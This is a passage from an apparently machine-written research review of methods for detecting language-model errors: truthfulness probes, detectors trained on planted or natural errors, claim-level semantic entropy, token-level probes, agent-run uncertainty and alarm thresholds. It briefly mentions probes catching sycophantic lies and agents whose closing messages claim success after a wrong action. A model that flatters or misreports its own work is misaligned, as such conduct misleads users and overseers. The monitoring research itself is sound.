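Two further experiments by Ying and colleagues support their view that general and specialized directions coexist. After the general directions were removed from the activations, probes still classified the kind of statement they had been trained on but were close to chance on other kinds. Shifting activations along a specialized direction made the model more confident in correct answers, while shifting them along the general one made it slightly less confident. The general direction may therefore be useful for reading the model's state but have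 little influence on the answers it gives.

Later training can change how these directions relate. Probes trained on factual and similar statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe validated on a base model would therefore need to be tested again on the chat version.

For short factual sentences, the evidence favors a shared direction, at least in the middle layers of sufficiently capable models. The evidence is much weaker for correctness across tasks. Mrykhin and Malykh's only test of varied training used two datasets, far fewer than the 40 that helped Liu et al. Ying and colleagues found a geometric measure of similarity between two probes that predicts transfer between their datasets almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). But computing it requires a probe already trained on the new kind of text, so developers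 can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on text that nobody has labeled.

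## Detectors trained on planted or automatically labelled errors

Azaria and Mitchell made false sentences by swapping values between the rows of a table. Other researchers do something similar with longer texts, planting an error in a correct summary or answer and training a detector to tell the altered version from the original. The detector reads finished text, so it can be run on any model's output, even if the model's internals are secret. It still counts as an uncertainty estimator, although it measures nothing inside the model that wrote the text.

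Planted errors are easy to produce, and their locations are known. Most of these detectors compare a text with a source document, so an error is any statement that the document does not support, even if it is true.

### A planted error beside a natural one

Suppose a news article contains these sentences: "The council approved the new library in March. Construction was due to begin in June, but the contractor withdrew, and the council has yet to find another."

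| Version | Summary |
|---|---|
| Correct | The council approved a new library in March, but construction has not begun. |
| Planted error | The council approved a new library in June, but construction has not begun. |
| Natural error | The council approved a new library in March, and construction began in June. |

A program planted the error by replacing one date with another from the same article. It could have picked any name or number, and a reader can catch the mistake by checking one sentence. The natural error is the kind a summarizer makes when it shortens a sentence and drops a qualification ("was due to"). It affects a whole clause, it is plausible, and the article does mention construction and June together. A reader has to read the rest of that sentence to notice the problem.

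Real output can also contain several errors that interact, as *OptArgus* (2026) notes for mathematical optimization models written by AI. But the detector in *HAD* (2025), trained mostly on planted errors, can mark only one wrong passage per text.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call errors natural if a model made them while doing its ordinary task and synthetic if researchers created them. Errors that researchers provoke, for instance by withholding a document the model needs, fall in between. Where an error comes from is a separate question from where its label comes from. Many recent detectors are trained on natural errors that another model has labelled.

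### Rule-based edits tested on real summaries

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built an early detector called FactCC. They took single sentences from CNN/Daily Mail news articles and made correct examples by leaving a sentence unchanged or paraphrasing it by translating it into another language and back. They made incorrect examples by negating the sentence or swapping a name, number or pronoun, so that "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". They trained BERT on about a million such examples to compare a sentence with the full article.

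FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 hand-labelled sentences from summaries by ten models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct and on incorrect sentences, so guessing gives 50%. BERT reached only 52% when trained on existing collections of human-written claims, so training on planted errors helped. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to plant with a rule.

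In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) measured how much accuracy such detectors lose on real errors. They trained some detectors on rule-based edits like FactCC's and others on a model's low-ranked paraphrases, which are more likely to contain mistakes. They made separate training sets from CNN/Daily Mail and from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy for three detector designs.

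| Training data | Planted errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Real summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | Real summaries, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | over 90% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | over 90% | 64–72% | 52–54% |

The type of error probably explains the near-chance results on XSum. About 60% of a strong summarizer's errors there added information that was not in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, summarizers mostly mixed up facts that were in the article, and planted errors such as swapped names and pronouns resemble those mistakes somewhat more closely. Training detectors on just 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries raised their accuracy on that dataset to between 66% and 79%. The best of these detectors had also been trained to identify which words were wrong.

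Another weakness of planted errors is that some edits don't create an error. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) give the example of a program that replaced "sinkhole" with "water" in a summary about a sinking fire truck. The edited summary was still consistent with the article, which described the sinkhole as waterlogged. They proposed using errors that models make themselves and automating only the labels. Five models of different sizes summarized CNN/Daily Mail articles, and FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, judged whether each summary was consistent with its article. When experts checked 100 of these labels, 89 were right.

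To compare this approach with planting, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples of each kind, all from CNN/Daily Mail articles. They mixed these with ANLI, a general set of examples about whether one text follows from another. These are the AUROC values on human-labelled summaries:

| Data added to ANLI | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.850 |
| FactCC's rule-based edits | 0.842 | 0.813 |
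| Falsesum (edits written by a trained model) | 0.878 | 0.754 |
| Real summaries labelled by FLAN-PaLM | 0.879 | 0.860 |

Training a detector on either kind of planted error improved its performance on the dataset the errors came from and worsened it on the other. Testing only on CNN/Daily Mail would have made Falsesum's edits seem as good for training as real errors.

Unrealistic errors and wrong labels weakened the planted data about equally. The model trained with Falsesum's edited summaries had an average AUROC of 0.808 over the whole benchmark. Relabelling the same summaries with FLAN-PaLM raised it to 0.853. Training with real summaries gave 0.864 with FLAN-PaLM's labels, and 0.855 after Gekhman and colleagues flipped enough of those labels to match Falsesum's estimated error rate.

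### Summaries by newer models

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tested twelve detectors on 660 summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts marked the unsupported passages, though they often disagreed until they had discussed the cases. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 58%, and the one trained on TrueTeacher's data had 54%.

These scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, only two or three of them can be right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%, however good they are elsewhere. It is not clear that planted training data also lowered the scores, since GPT-4o scored only 56% with a simple prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025)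 reports 79.5% for GPT-4o on FaithBench with a different prompting method, and 84.0% for o3-mini, so most of the errors were detectable.

### Direct comparisons

*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) compares planted and natural errors in long image captions. Models had to mark the words that were wrong. Their F1 score combines precision (the share of marked words that were wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that they marked), and a perfect score is 1.

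| Model | F1, planted errors | F1, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The paper's explanation is that a planted error is a local change to clean text, whereas a model's own error is connected to how it wrote the caption. Some of the gap could also come from the base rate, because F1 falls when fewer words are wrong. The detectors ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of error, so planted errors could still be used to identify the better ones, but scores on planted errors greatly overstated how well the detectors would do on models' own errors.

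*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for training on planted errors. Its detector, trained on false statements planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, found all 20 of the real errors that people had identified in 1,161 reviews from another conference. With so few errors, the detector's true recall could be lower, since a detector with 86% recall would find all 20 about one time in twenty. The false-alarm rate was 22.1%, so if each error was in a different review, there were about 250 false alarms and only about 7% of the flagged reviews contained a real error. Performance hardly changed on reviews in which a different language model had planted the errors, but that only tests transfer between sets of planted errors.

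According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), machine translation researchers had earlier argued that planted errors differ fundamentally from the errors real translation systems make. They also found that a system's own probability for its translation often detected real errors about as well as more complex measures did.

### Removing evidence instead of changing the claim

The best case for synthetic training data comes from *MiniCheck* (2024). Its researchers mostly left the claim alone and changed the document, so that a claim lost its support without any visible edit. One of their two methods works as follows:

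1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that a bridge closed in May, these might be "The bridge closed a month after the inspection" and "The inspection took place in April."
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all the sentences, which therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences and checks that the fact no longer follows.

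The other method starts from human-written articles. GPT-4 summarizes part of an article in one sentence, a program deletes sentences from that part one at a time, and GPT-4 checks whether the summary still follows.

The researchers trained a model with 770 million parameters on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from ANLI. They tested it on ten human-labelled datasets, mostly of sentences that language models had written, with no planted errors. It averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, which cost over 400 times as much to run, and 70.4% for the best earlier specialized detector. When trained without the synthetic examples, the model averaged only 59.9%. Tuning the threshold separately for each dataset raised the average only to 75.1%, so the default threshold also worked well on these datasets.

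Several features of the data may explain this success. The same claim appears with both labels, so the detector can't rely on recognizing edited wording and has to check the claim against the document. It also has to combine several sentences, as a reader would to catch the natural error about the library. Removing evidence produces unsupported information, a kind of error that was common on XSum and that rule-based edits reproduced poorly. Adding the synthetic examples raised accuracy on XSum summaries from 59.4% to 74.3%.

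The researchers also tried a simpler method, having GPT-4 insert errors into summaries. A detector trained on these summaries did worse than chance on documents made by the four-step method above. This supports the idea that how the training data is made matters, but the test documents were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how much it matters for real text. The labels apparently didn't need to be perfect, since only about 79% of the synthetic labels matched the researchers' agreed judgment.

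MiniCheck's accuracy ranged from 59.0% on answers to experts' questions, where GPT-4 did no better, to 86.2% on reasoning steps checked against Wikipedia. On FaithBench, its three versions scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. FaithBench's summaries were selected using five other detectors, but cases on which other detectors disagree are probably hard for MiniCheck too.

### Natural errors from other models and subjects

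Two studies trained detectors on errors that models had actually made, then tested them on a different model or subject. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector that scores every token of a worked answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained probes on the activations of a separate "observer" model as it read a source text, a question and a finished response.

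| | Token-level detector | Grounding probes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in training | GPT-4o-mini's own, in maths answers | Six models' own, in responses based on a source text |
| Training labels | From four other language models | From people |
| What changed in the test | The model writing the answers; the subject | The model writing the responses; the dataset |
| Test labels | From GPT-5 and o3, or GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for code | From people, or known by construction for planted errors |

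For the token-level detector, four critic models marked the errors in each maths answer. Min and colleagues averaged these marks, giving more weight to critics whose marks better fitted a validation set. After training on maths alone, the detector also worked well on GPT-4o-mini's answers to science and finance questions, and on maths answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Qwen model. It did much worse on code and on answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows F1 for the 8-billion-parameter version on answers that contain errors.

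| Training data | Model writing the answers | Maths | Code (CodeElo) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini maths | GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.413 |
| GPT-4o-mini maths | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.414 | 0.224 | 0.276 |
| Maths and code from both models | GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Maths and code from both models | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.425 | 0.682 | 0.568 |

More varied training data largely fixed the problem on code but also increased false alarms. The detector flagged 10.0% of tokens in Gemini's correct LiveCodeBench answers, up from 2.4%. F1 barely improved on Gemini's maths answers, even though the new data included such answers, so a lack of similar examples can't be the whole explanation. Gemini's errors may be subtler or take up fewer tokens.

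Automatic labels also limit which errors the scores cover. Wrong answers in which GPT-5 and o3 marked no error were in neither test group, so the results apply only to errors that those models can find. Min and colleagues also discarded wrong answers from training when the critics found no error in them.

The grounding probes were trained on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models to question answering, summarization and data-to-text tasks. People marked the words that the source did not support. Each probe averages an observer model's middle-layer activations over the response and applies logistic regression. With four observers, AUROC on the test responses was between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same observers directly whether a response contained unsupported content gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, though with a single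 untuned prompt.

To test whether the probes transfer to an unseen model, Rathmayr and colleagues left each of the six models out of training in turn. Because all six had responded to the same source texts, the researchers also ran a version that excluded the test sources from training. In that version, AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, with changes for individual models ranging from −0.018 to +0.013. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on one model's style, but all six models date from 2023 and did the same tasks.

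A fixed threshold carried over less well. About 10% of responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contained errors, compared with 35% overall. At the default threshold, the largest observer's probe had an F1 of about 0.40 on these two models and 0.763 on all six.

The probes also transferred unevenly to HaluEval, which contains errors that a language model was prompted to write. Their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but 0.643 to 0.704 on summarization, even though RAGTruth also includes summaries. Datasets for the same task may therefore contain different kinds of errors.

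Training on human labels seems to have helped. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on up to 428,619 quiz answers, which a program had graded by word overlap with a reference answer. Without a source text to read, these probes reached AUROCs of only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth. Other settings also differed from those of the probes trained on human labels, but removing the largest of these differences still left a gap of 0.08 to 0.21. On the same responses, MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect, a text-based detector trained on RAGTruth's human labels. This comparison may be unfair to MiniCheck because it was built to check one sentence at a time but had to judge whole responses here.

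### Resemblance to the overseen model's errors

Whether a detector transfers depends on how closely the errors in its training data resemble those of the model it oversees. Natural errors are not necessarily a better match than planted ones. Goyal and Durrett also tested the detectors trained on human-labelled XSum summaries on CNN/Daily Mail. The best reached 55.9%, far below the 76.7% achieved by training on rule-based edits of CNN/Daily Mail text. The edits, though crude, were closer to the mistakes that summarizers made on those articles.

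A detector can do well on planted errors even when they are a poor match for real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. It failed on real images, but testing it only on synthetic images would not have revealed this. In ordinary training, error rates on synthetic and real images were somewhat related. Even so, Goyal and Durrett saw accuracy on real summaries fluctuate widely during training while accuracy on planted errors stayed constant.

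Developers who train on planted errors therefore still need a labelled sample of output from the model being overseen, to choose between versions of the detector and to estimate its accuracy. They need a new sample when that model changes, unless they have evidence that the change matters little. The RAGTruth results provide such evidence only for models of one generation.

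## Short-answer methods applied to long passages

Suppose a model writes a biography that contains 30 claims, four of them false. Most of the estimators described so far would give the whole biography one score. A system using that score could either block the text, losing 26 correct claims, or release it without showing the reader which four are false. Predicting whether the biography contains any error would also add little information, because if every claim independently has a 4-in-30 chance of being false, about 99% of such biographies contain at least one error.

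To estimate uncertainty in long passages, researchers have tried splitting the passage into claims and applying a short-answer estimator to each one. They have also tried training probes that score the text word by word.

### Splitting a passage into claims

Another language model usually splits the passage into claims. Bakman and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to list every factual claim in a passage as a sentence that makes sense by itself, with full names in place of pronouns. Many of these sentences still held more than one claim, so the researchers ran the splitter again on each sentence. A five-sentence description of the games company Blizzard Entertainment became 17 claims.

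Some of these claims are harder to check than others. "Blizzard Entertainment was founded in 1991" is either right or wrong, but the claim that the company is renowned for its storytelling could hardly be shown false. The claims are also not independent. Llama-3 8B wrote that the actor Andrew Shue starred in the film *Mallrats* alongside Jason Lee and Jeremy London. Shue was not in the film, and the splitter turned this one mistake into three false claims. A thousand claims from fifty passages therefore give a less precise AUROC than a thousand separate questions would.

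Splitting also leaves no question to pair with each sentence, and a short-answer estimator such as semantic entropy needs both a question and an answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that having the model rewrite the sentence several times and comparing the versions fails on biographies, because one version may describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. The variation then reflects uncertainty about what to mention next, even if the model knows all the facts.

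### Semantic entropy on biographies

Farquhar and colleagues solved this by working backwards from each claim to questions that it might answer:

1. GPT-4 lists the claims in a biography it has written.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions, avoiding yes-or-no questions and any that give the claim away.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible.
4. The semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim gives a score for each question. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

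The researchers tested semantic entropy on biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers judged false after checking each claim by hand. Semantic entropy ranked the claims substantially better than two baselines. One baseline asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and the other showed GPT-4 the new answers before asking. The second baseline did slightly better than semantic entropy once the system had discarded the most suspect 20% of claims.

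The same paper includes a much larger test on short questions, with five datasets and six open models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 on that test, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.687 for a simple probe. Farquhar and colleagues plot the AUROC for the biographies in a bar chart but don't state its value in the text. Comparing the two tests would not isolate the effect of length, because GPT-4 wrote the biographies and smaller models answered the short questions. The biography test is also small. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way if the claims were independent, and the margin is larger because claims from the same biography are related.

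The experiment therefore showed that a short-answer method can be made to work on paragraphs, but not how much accuracy it loses there. Farquhar and colleagues traced most of the procedure's errors to the question-writing step, because the questions sometimes missed the point of the claim. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since each claim needs 18 new answers, or 540 for a biography with thirty claims.

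### Three ways to question a claim

Bakman and colleagues tested whether other estimators could make the same move, and compared three ways of giving an estimator the question it needs. Their prompts use a passage on dystopian literature as an example. For the claim that George Orwell wrote *1984*, the three ways work like this:

| Method | Question | Answer that the estimator scores |
|---|---|---|
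| Original question | "What themes are commonly explored in 20th-century dystopian literature?" | The claim |
| New question | "Who has written the novel 1984?" | The claim |
| New question, new answer | "Who has written the novel 1984?" | The model's new answer if it agrees with the claim; if not, the claim gets the highest uncertainty |

The study used 50 questions from each of two datasets. One contains requests for biographies, and the other contains questions about objects, such as the World Trade Organization, in 38 subject areas. Llama-3 8B's replies contained 3,544 claims and GPT-4o-mini's contained 2,339. An automatic checker labelled each claim by searching Google and using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the results supported it.

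Generating a new question and a new answer generally worked best, and reusing the original question worked worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores improved the results, with few exceptions. Estimators ranked claims better in the biographies than in the broader dataset. In both, the prediction-rejection ratios were noticeably lower than on TriviaQA, where the best single estimator reached 0.78 with Llama-3 8B and 0.77 with GPT-4o-mini.

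It isn't clear how much the estimators contribute to the best method's performance. The new-answer method assigns the highest uncertainty to any claim that the model doesn't repeat, whichever estimator is in use. This rule is itself a disagreement test, and it helps a token-probability score as much as it helps semantic entropy. Comparing the full method with the disagreement test alone would show what each estimator adds.

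Turning a claim into a question can also produce a question with several right answers. One of the Blizzard claims is that the company's successful franchises include *Diablo*. If the question asks for a successful Blizzard franchise, the model may correctly answer *Warcraft*. A strict check for agreement would then give a true claim the highest uncertainty. Averaging over several questions reduces this problem because some will be more specific, which may partly explain why five questions worked better than one.

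### Probes that score every word

Asking the model again is slow, and it separates each claim from the passage it came from. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that run while the model generates text. They labelled entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, rather than whole claims, because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text.

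To get labelled text, the researchers wrote a set of prompts about ten times the size of an existing set of 2,280. The new prompts cover specialised topics, biographies, court cases and requests for references, and each asks for as many specific details as possible, which encourages errors. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for every entity in the replies and labelled it supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two labels as errors.

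To check Claude's labels, a person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. As a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

The simpler of their two probes is linear. For each token i, it takes the activations hᵢ from a layer near the end of the model and computes

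pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The score for an entity is the highest pᵢ among its tokens. Training starts by fitting the label to every token of an entity and gradually shifts to fitting only the highest-scoring one. In "born in 2002", the last two digits may be the only mistake, so it would be misleading to teach the probe that "born" is wrong. The second kind of probe also trains a small set of added weights throughout the model.

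The main probes were trained on about 25,000 replies from five models, a mix of long texts and TriviaQA answers. The table shows AUROCs for two versions of Llama. LongFact contains long factual replies like those in the training data. The training data did not include HealthBench (long medical replies) or MATH (worked solutions to maths problems).

| Test set | Semantic entropy, 8B | Linear probe, 8B | With added weights, 8B | Semantic entropy, 70B | Linear probe, 70B | With added weights, 70B |
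|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes did no worse on medical text, although they had never trained on HealthBench. The MATH result is more surprising, because probes trained on other kinds of question usually do badly on mathematics. A MATH solution's score is the highest score of any token in it, which tends to rise with length. Harder problems need longer solutions, so length alone could give some ranking ability. But length can't explain the whole result, because token entropy and perplexity, scored by the same rule, reached only 0.69 to 0.78.

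The comparison may understate how well semantic entropy works on long text. Obeso and colleagues computed it by cutting the text just before an entity and sampling ten continuations. Farquhar and colleagues rejected a similar shortcut because a sentence that begins "She was born in" can correctly continue with a year or a town. The version that generates questions about each claim might have done better.

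The trivia scores are also inflated by the way the questions were selected. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept it only if all five were right or all five were wrong. This removed the questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, which are the hardest to classify. Kang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.799 for semantic entropy on trivia with the closely related Llama-3 8B, compared with 0.910 on the filtered questions. The filter therefore probably explains some of the apparent drop from trivia to long text.

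The same caution applies to a test in which Obeso and colleagues asked each model whether a sentence it had written contained an error. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.58 to 0.68 on long text, and fine-tuning the models for this task helped only slightly.

Even with the best probes, a reviewer still has a lot of work to do. With the added weights, the 70B probe found 72% of the unsupported entities in LongFact at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At those rates, in a biography with 30 entities, four of them false, it would flag about three of the false ones and three of the 26 correct ones.

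On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, the researchers also had the model stop and abstain whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Per 100 questions, Llama-3.3 70B's wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but its right answers also fell, from about 21 to 10.

Labelling entities also misses errors in which a sentence wrongly links two real people or events. Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase in such cases, as when a reply blamed a particular senator for a treaty's failure. But the median label covered only five tokens.

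### Short training data and long test data

Trivia answers are far easier to label than long replies, so it would be convenient to train a probe on trivia and use it on long text. Obeso and colleagues tested whether this works, using linear probes on Llama-3.1 8B. They trained some probes only on TriviaQA answers and others only on long replies, with varying amounts of data, and tested both groups of probes on both types of text.

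| Training data | Tested on long replies | Tested on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia only | About 0.10 AUROC behind probes trained on long replies | Reference |
| Long replies only | Reference | Less than 0.05 AUROC behind probes trained on trivia |

The trivia probes improved on long text as their training set grew, but the gap of about 0.10 remained at every size tested. Transfer from long text to trivia was much easier. This fits the LoVeC result, where training on long passages also carried over to trivia.

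Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in the data rather than the capacity of the probes. The experiment supports this explanation, since both kinds of probe have the same form and read the same layer. A linear probe can work well on long replies, but training one on trivia doesn't produce that result.

Training a probe on more trivia questions isn't enough to make it work on long text. The probe can fall short because it has seen too few examples to find the best direction for trivia, or because that direction differs from the best one for long text. More trivia questions help only with the first problem. If several directions separate right from wrong trivia answers equally well, adding trivia questions won't help identify which of them also works in the middle of a paragraph.

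The two directions may differ for several reasons. A trivia answer contains one labelled entity, which directly answers the question. A long reply mixes right and wrong entities of many kinds, and the activations at each one also carry information about the sentences before it. A probe trained on long replies has to learn to ignore that information, which is absent from the trivia training data. The filter on the trivia questions widens the difference by removing the intermediate cases that long replies are likely to contain.

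Part of the gap may come from the labels. Claude labelled both the long training replies and the long test replies, and it counted entities it could not verify as errors. A probe trained on those labels can learn to flag obscure facts, true or not, which gives it an advantage on the test that a probe trained on trivia lacks. The number of labels could also matter, since one long reply supplies many labelled entities and one trivia answer supplies only one. Training on unfiltered trivia and testing against human labels would help show how much of the 0.10 gap is a real failure to transfer.

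Changing the model affected a probe's AUROC less than changing the format did. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe from one model to read another model's long replies, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the probe's own model. For someone with a limited labelling budget, long replies from a different model would therefore be more useful than trivia answers from the model in use. Probes on larger models consistently did better.

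A follow-up using the same annotations reports less encouraging results for the easy direction. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe and a small neural network on Qwen2.5 7B with the long-text labels, then tested both on other data. The figures are recall at a false-alarm rate of 10%, counted by token.

| Test set | Linear probe | Small neural network |
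|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| HealthBench | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The linear probe still worked on long medical replies but failed on trivia, whereas the neural network worked on both. If this is right, transfer from long text to short answers depends on the probe's design and training, and two probes that seem equally good on long text can differ greatly on short answers. But the evidence is weak. The trivia answers came from Llama-3.1 8B rather than Qwen, so the model changed along with the format. The paper's AUROC column also repeats its accuracy column digit for digit, which suggests a reporting error. And Liang and Wang score single tokens while Obeso and colleagues score entities, so their results are not directly comparable.

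### Agents that work in many steps

A biography can give the wrong birthplace and still get the date of death right. Errors are more likely to affect later steps when the model is an agent, which calls tools and changes records over many turns. If it looks up the wrong customer in its second action, everything it does afterwards may be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines the quantity to estimate as the joint uncertainty of the whole run, with scoring a single answer as the special case of a one-step run.

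*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tests whether short-answer estimators still work on whole runs. It uses five models, from Qwen2.5 7B to MiniMax-M3, and four sets of tasks. One set tests the use of software tools over several turns. The others simulate customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, with GPT-4.1 mini playing the customer. The benchmarks grade each run as a success or a failure, mostly by checking the final state of a database or the actions taken. These tasks are still controlled, so they test the move from one answer to many steps but not the further difficulty of open-ended work.

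The researchers adapted three kinds of method to score a run. They combined the token probabilities of the separate actions into one number, asked the model to judge its own transcript, or ran the task three more times and measured agreement. They measured agreement by how similar the closing messages or sets of actions were, or by whether a second model judged the outcomes to be the same. For each combination of model and task set, they took the best AUROC that any version of a method achieved. The table shows the averages.

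| Method | Extra runs | Average of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0 | 0.628 |
| The model's judgment of its own run | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement between closing messages | 3 | 0.603 |
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | 3 | 0.686 |

These averages favour methods that come in many versions, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Agreement between outcomes had only one version, so 0.686 is close to what a user would get. Agreement between actions had four, and a user who had to choose one in advance would probably get less than 0.705. Token probabilities did poorly despite having the most versions.

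Comparing closing messages is the closest to an unchanged short-answer method, and it performed worst on average. A closing message is mostly the agent's own account of what it did, which can be wrong. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight in one run and the right one in the next may write "Your booking is confirmed" both times.

Token probabilities failed in a different way, because the result depended on whether the score used the average over all actions, the least certain action, the first or the last. For Qwen3.5 9B on the telephone tasks, averaging the actions' probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.73, and using only the first action gave 0.23. Of 240 combinations of model, task set and scoring rule, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, and 21 of those had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5.

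No rule chosen on one task set could be trusted on another. With GPT-4o mini, scoring a run by its least certain action, with an adjustment for length, reached 0.72 on the shop tasks but 0.24 on the telephone tasks, where reversing the rule would have worked better. Only 12 of the 114 telephone runs succeeded, so the 0.24 is imprecise, but it is far below 0.72.

Agreement between outcomes was also unreliable on those telephone runs, with an AUROC of 0.34. When nearly every run fails, two runs that agree have usually failed in the same way, so a high failure rate worsens the problem of consistent errors. Even the model's judgment of its own run, the best low-compute method overall, had AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.70 on the airline tasks, depending on the model and how the researchers asked for the judgment. There were only 50 airline tasks, so many of the differences there could be due to chance.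 Bouchard and Chauhan advise revalidating any method for each model and domain.

All of these scores come after the run has ended, when the agent may already have cancelled a booking or issued a refund. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues for estimating reliability at each step from the history so far, so that a person can step in before the next action. Bouchard and Chauhan came closest to this in a small test on the airline tasks. They kept the transcript fixed and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action. The AUROC was at most 0.588, so the consistency of the next action was a poor predictor of whether the whole task would succeed.

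One reason may be that a step can look certain only because of an earlier mistake. For example, after an agent opens the wrong account, its choice of which button to press next will have low uncertainty. *UProp* (2025) addresses this by dividing the uncertainty at each step into a part from the current situation and a part inherited from earlier decisions, and finds that the inherited part matters. Bouchard and Chauhan tried simpler rules of this kind, modelled on a method called SAUP. On the customer-service tasks, the best of these rules averaged an AUROC of 0.434, compared with 0.53 for the probability of the last action alone.

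## Alarm thresholds set on one kind of question and used on another

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which measure ranking. An alarm also needs a threshold, set using graded answers, and that threshold can fail on new questions even if the ranking holds.

Suppose a developer wants an alarm that catches 90% of wrong answers. The developer grades 20 answers and finds that a threshold of 50 does this for them. The developer then uses the same threshold on a different kind of question, where every score is 15 points lower.

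| | Graded questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of wrong answers | 95, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 60, 58, 55, 45 | 80, 75, 70, 65, 60, 55, 45, 43, 40, 30 |
| Scores of right answers | 57, 48, 42, 40, 35, 32, 30, 25, 22, 20 | 42, 33, 27, 25, 20, 17, 15, 10, 7, 5 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Recall at a threshold of 50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate at a threshold of 50 | 0.10 | 0 |

The order of the answers hasn't changed, so the AUROC hasn't either, but the alarm now misses four wrong answers instead of one. A threshold of 35 would restore the original performance exactly, but the developer can't know that without grading some of the new answers. Until then, the drop from ten alarms to six could look like an improvement in the model.

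*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a case of this with probes that detect compliance rather than errors. The researchers fitted a probe and a threshold in each of 20 domains and tested them in all the others. The AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. But thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 5% gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, and 26% or more in about one in twenty domain pairs.

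### Thresholds from trivia and from school maths

Bakman and colleagues measured how well thresholds carry over for 19 uncertainty estimators. They set each threshold on 500 graded questions, tested it on 1,000 others from TriviaQA, and repeated the experiment five times. The graded questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (another trivia set), or GSM8K (school maths problems).

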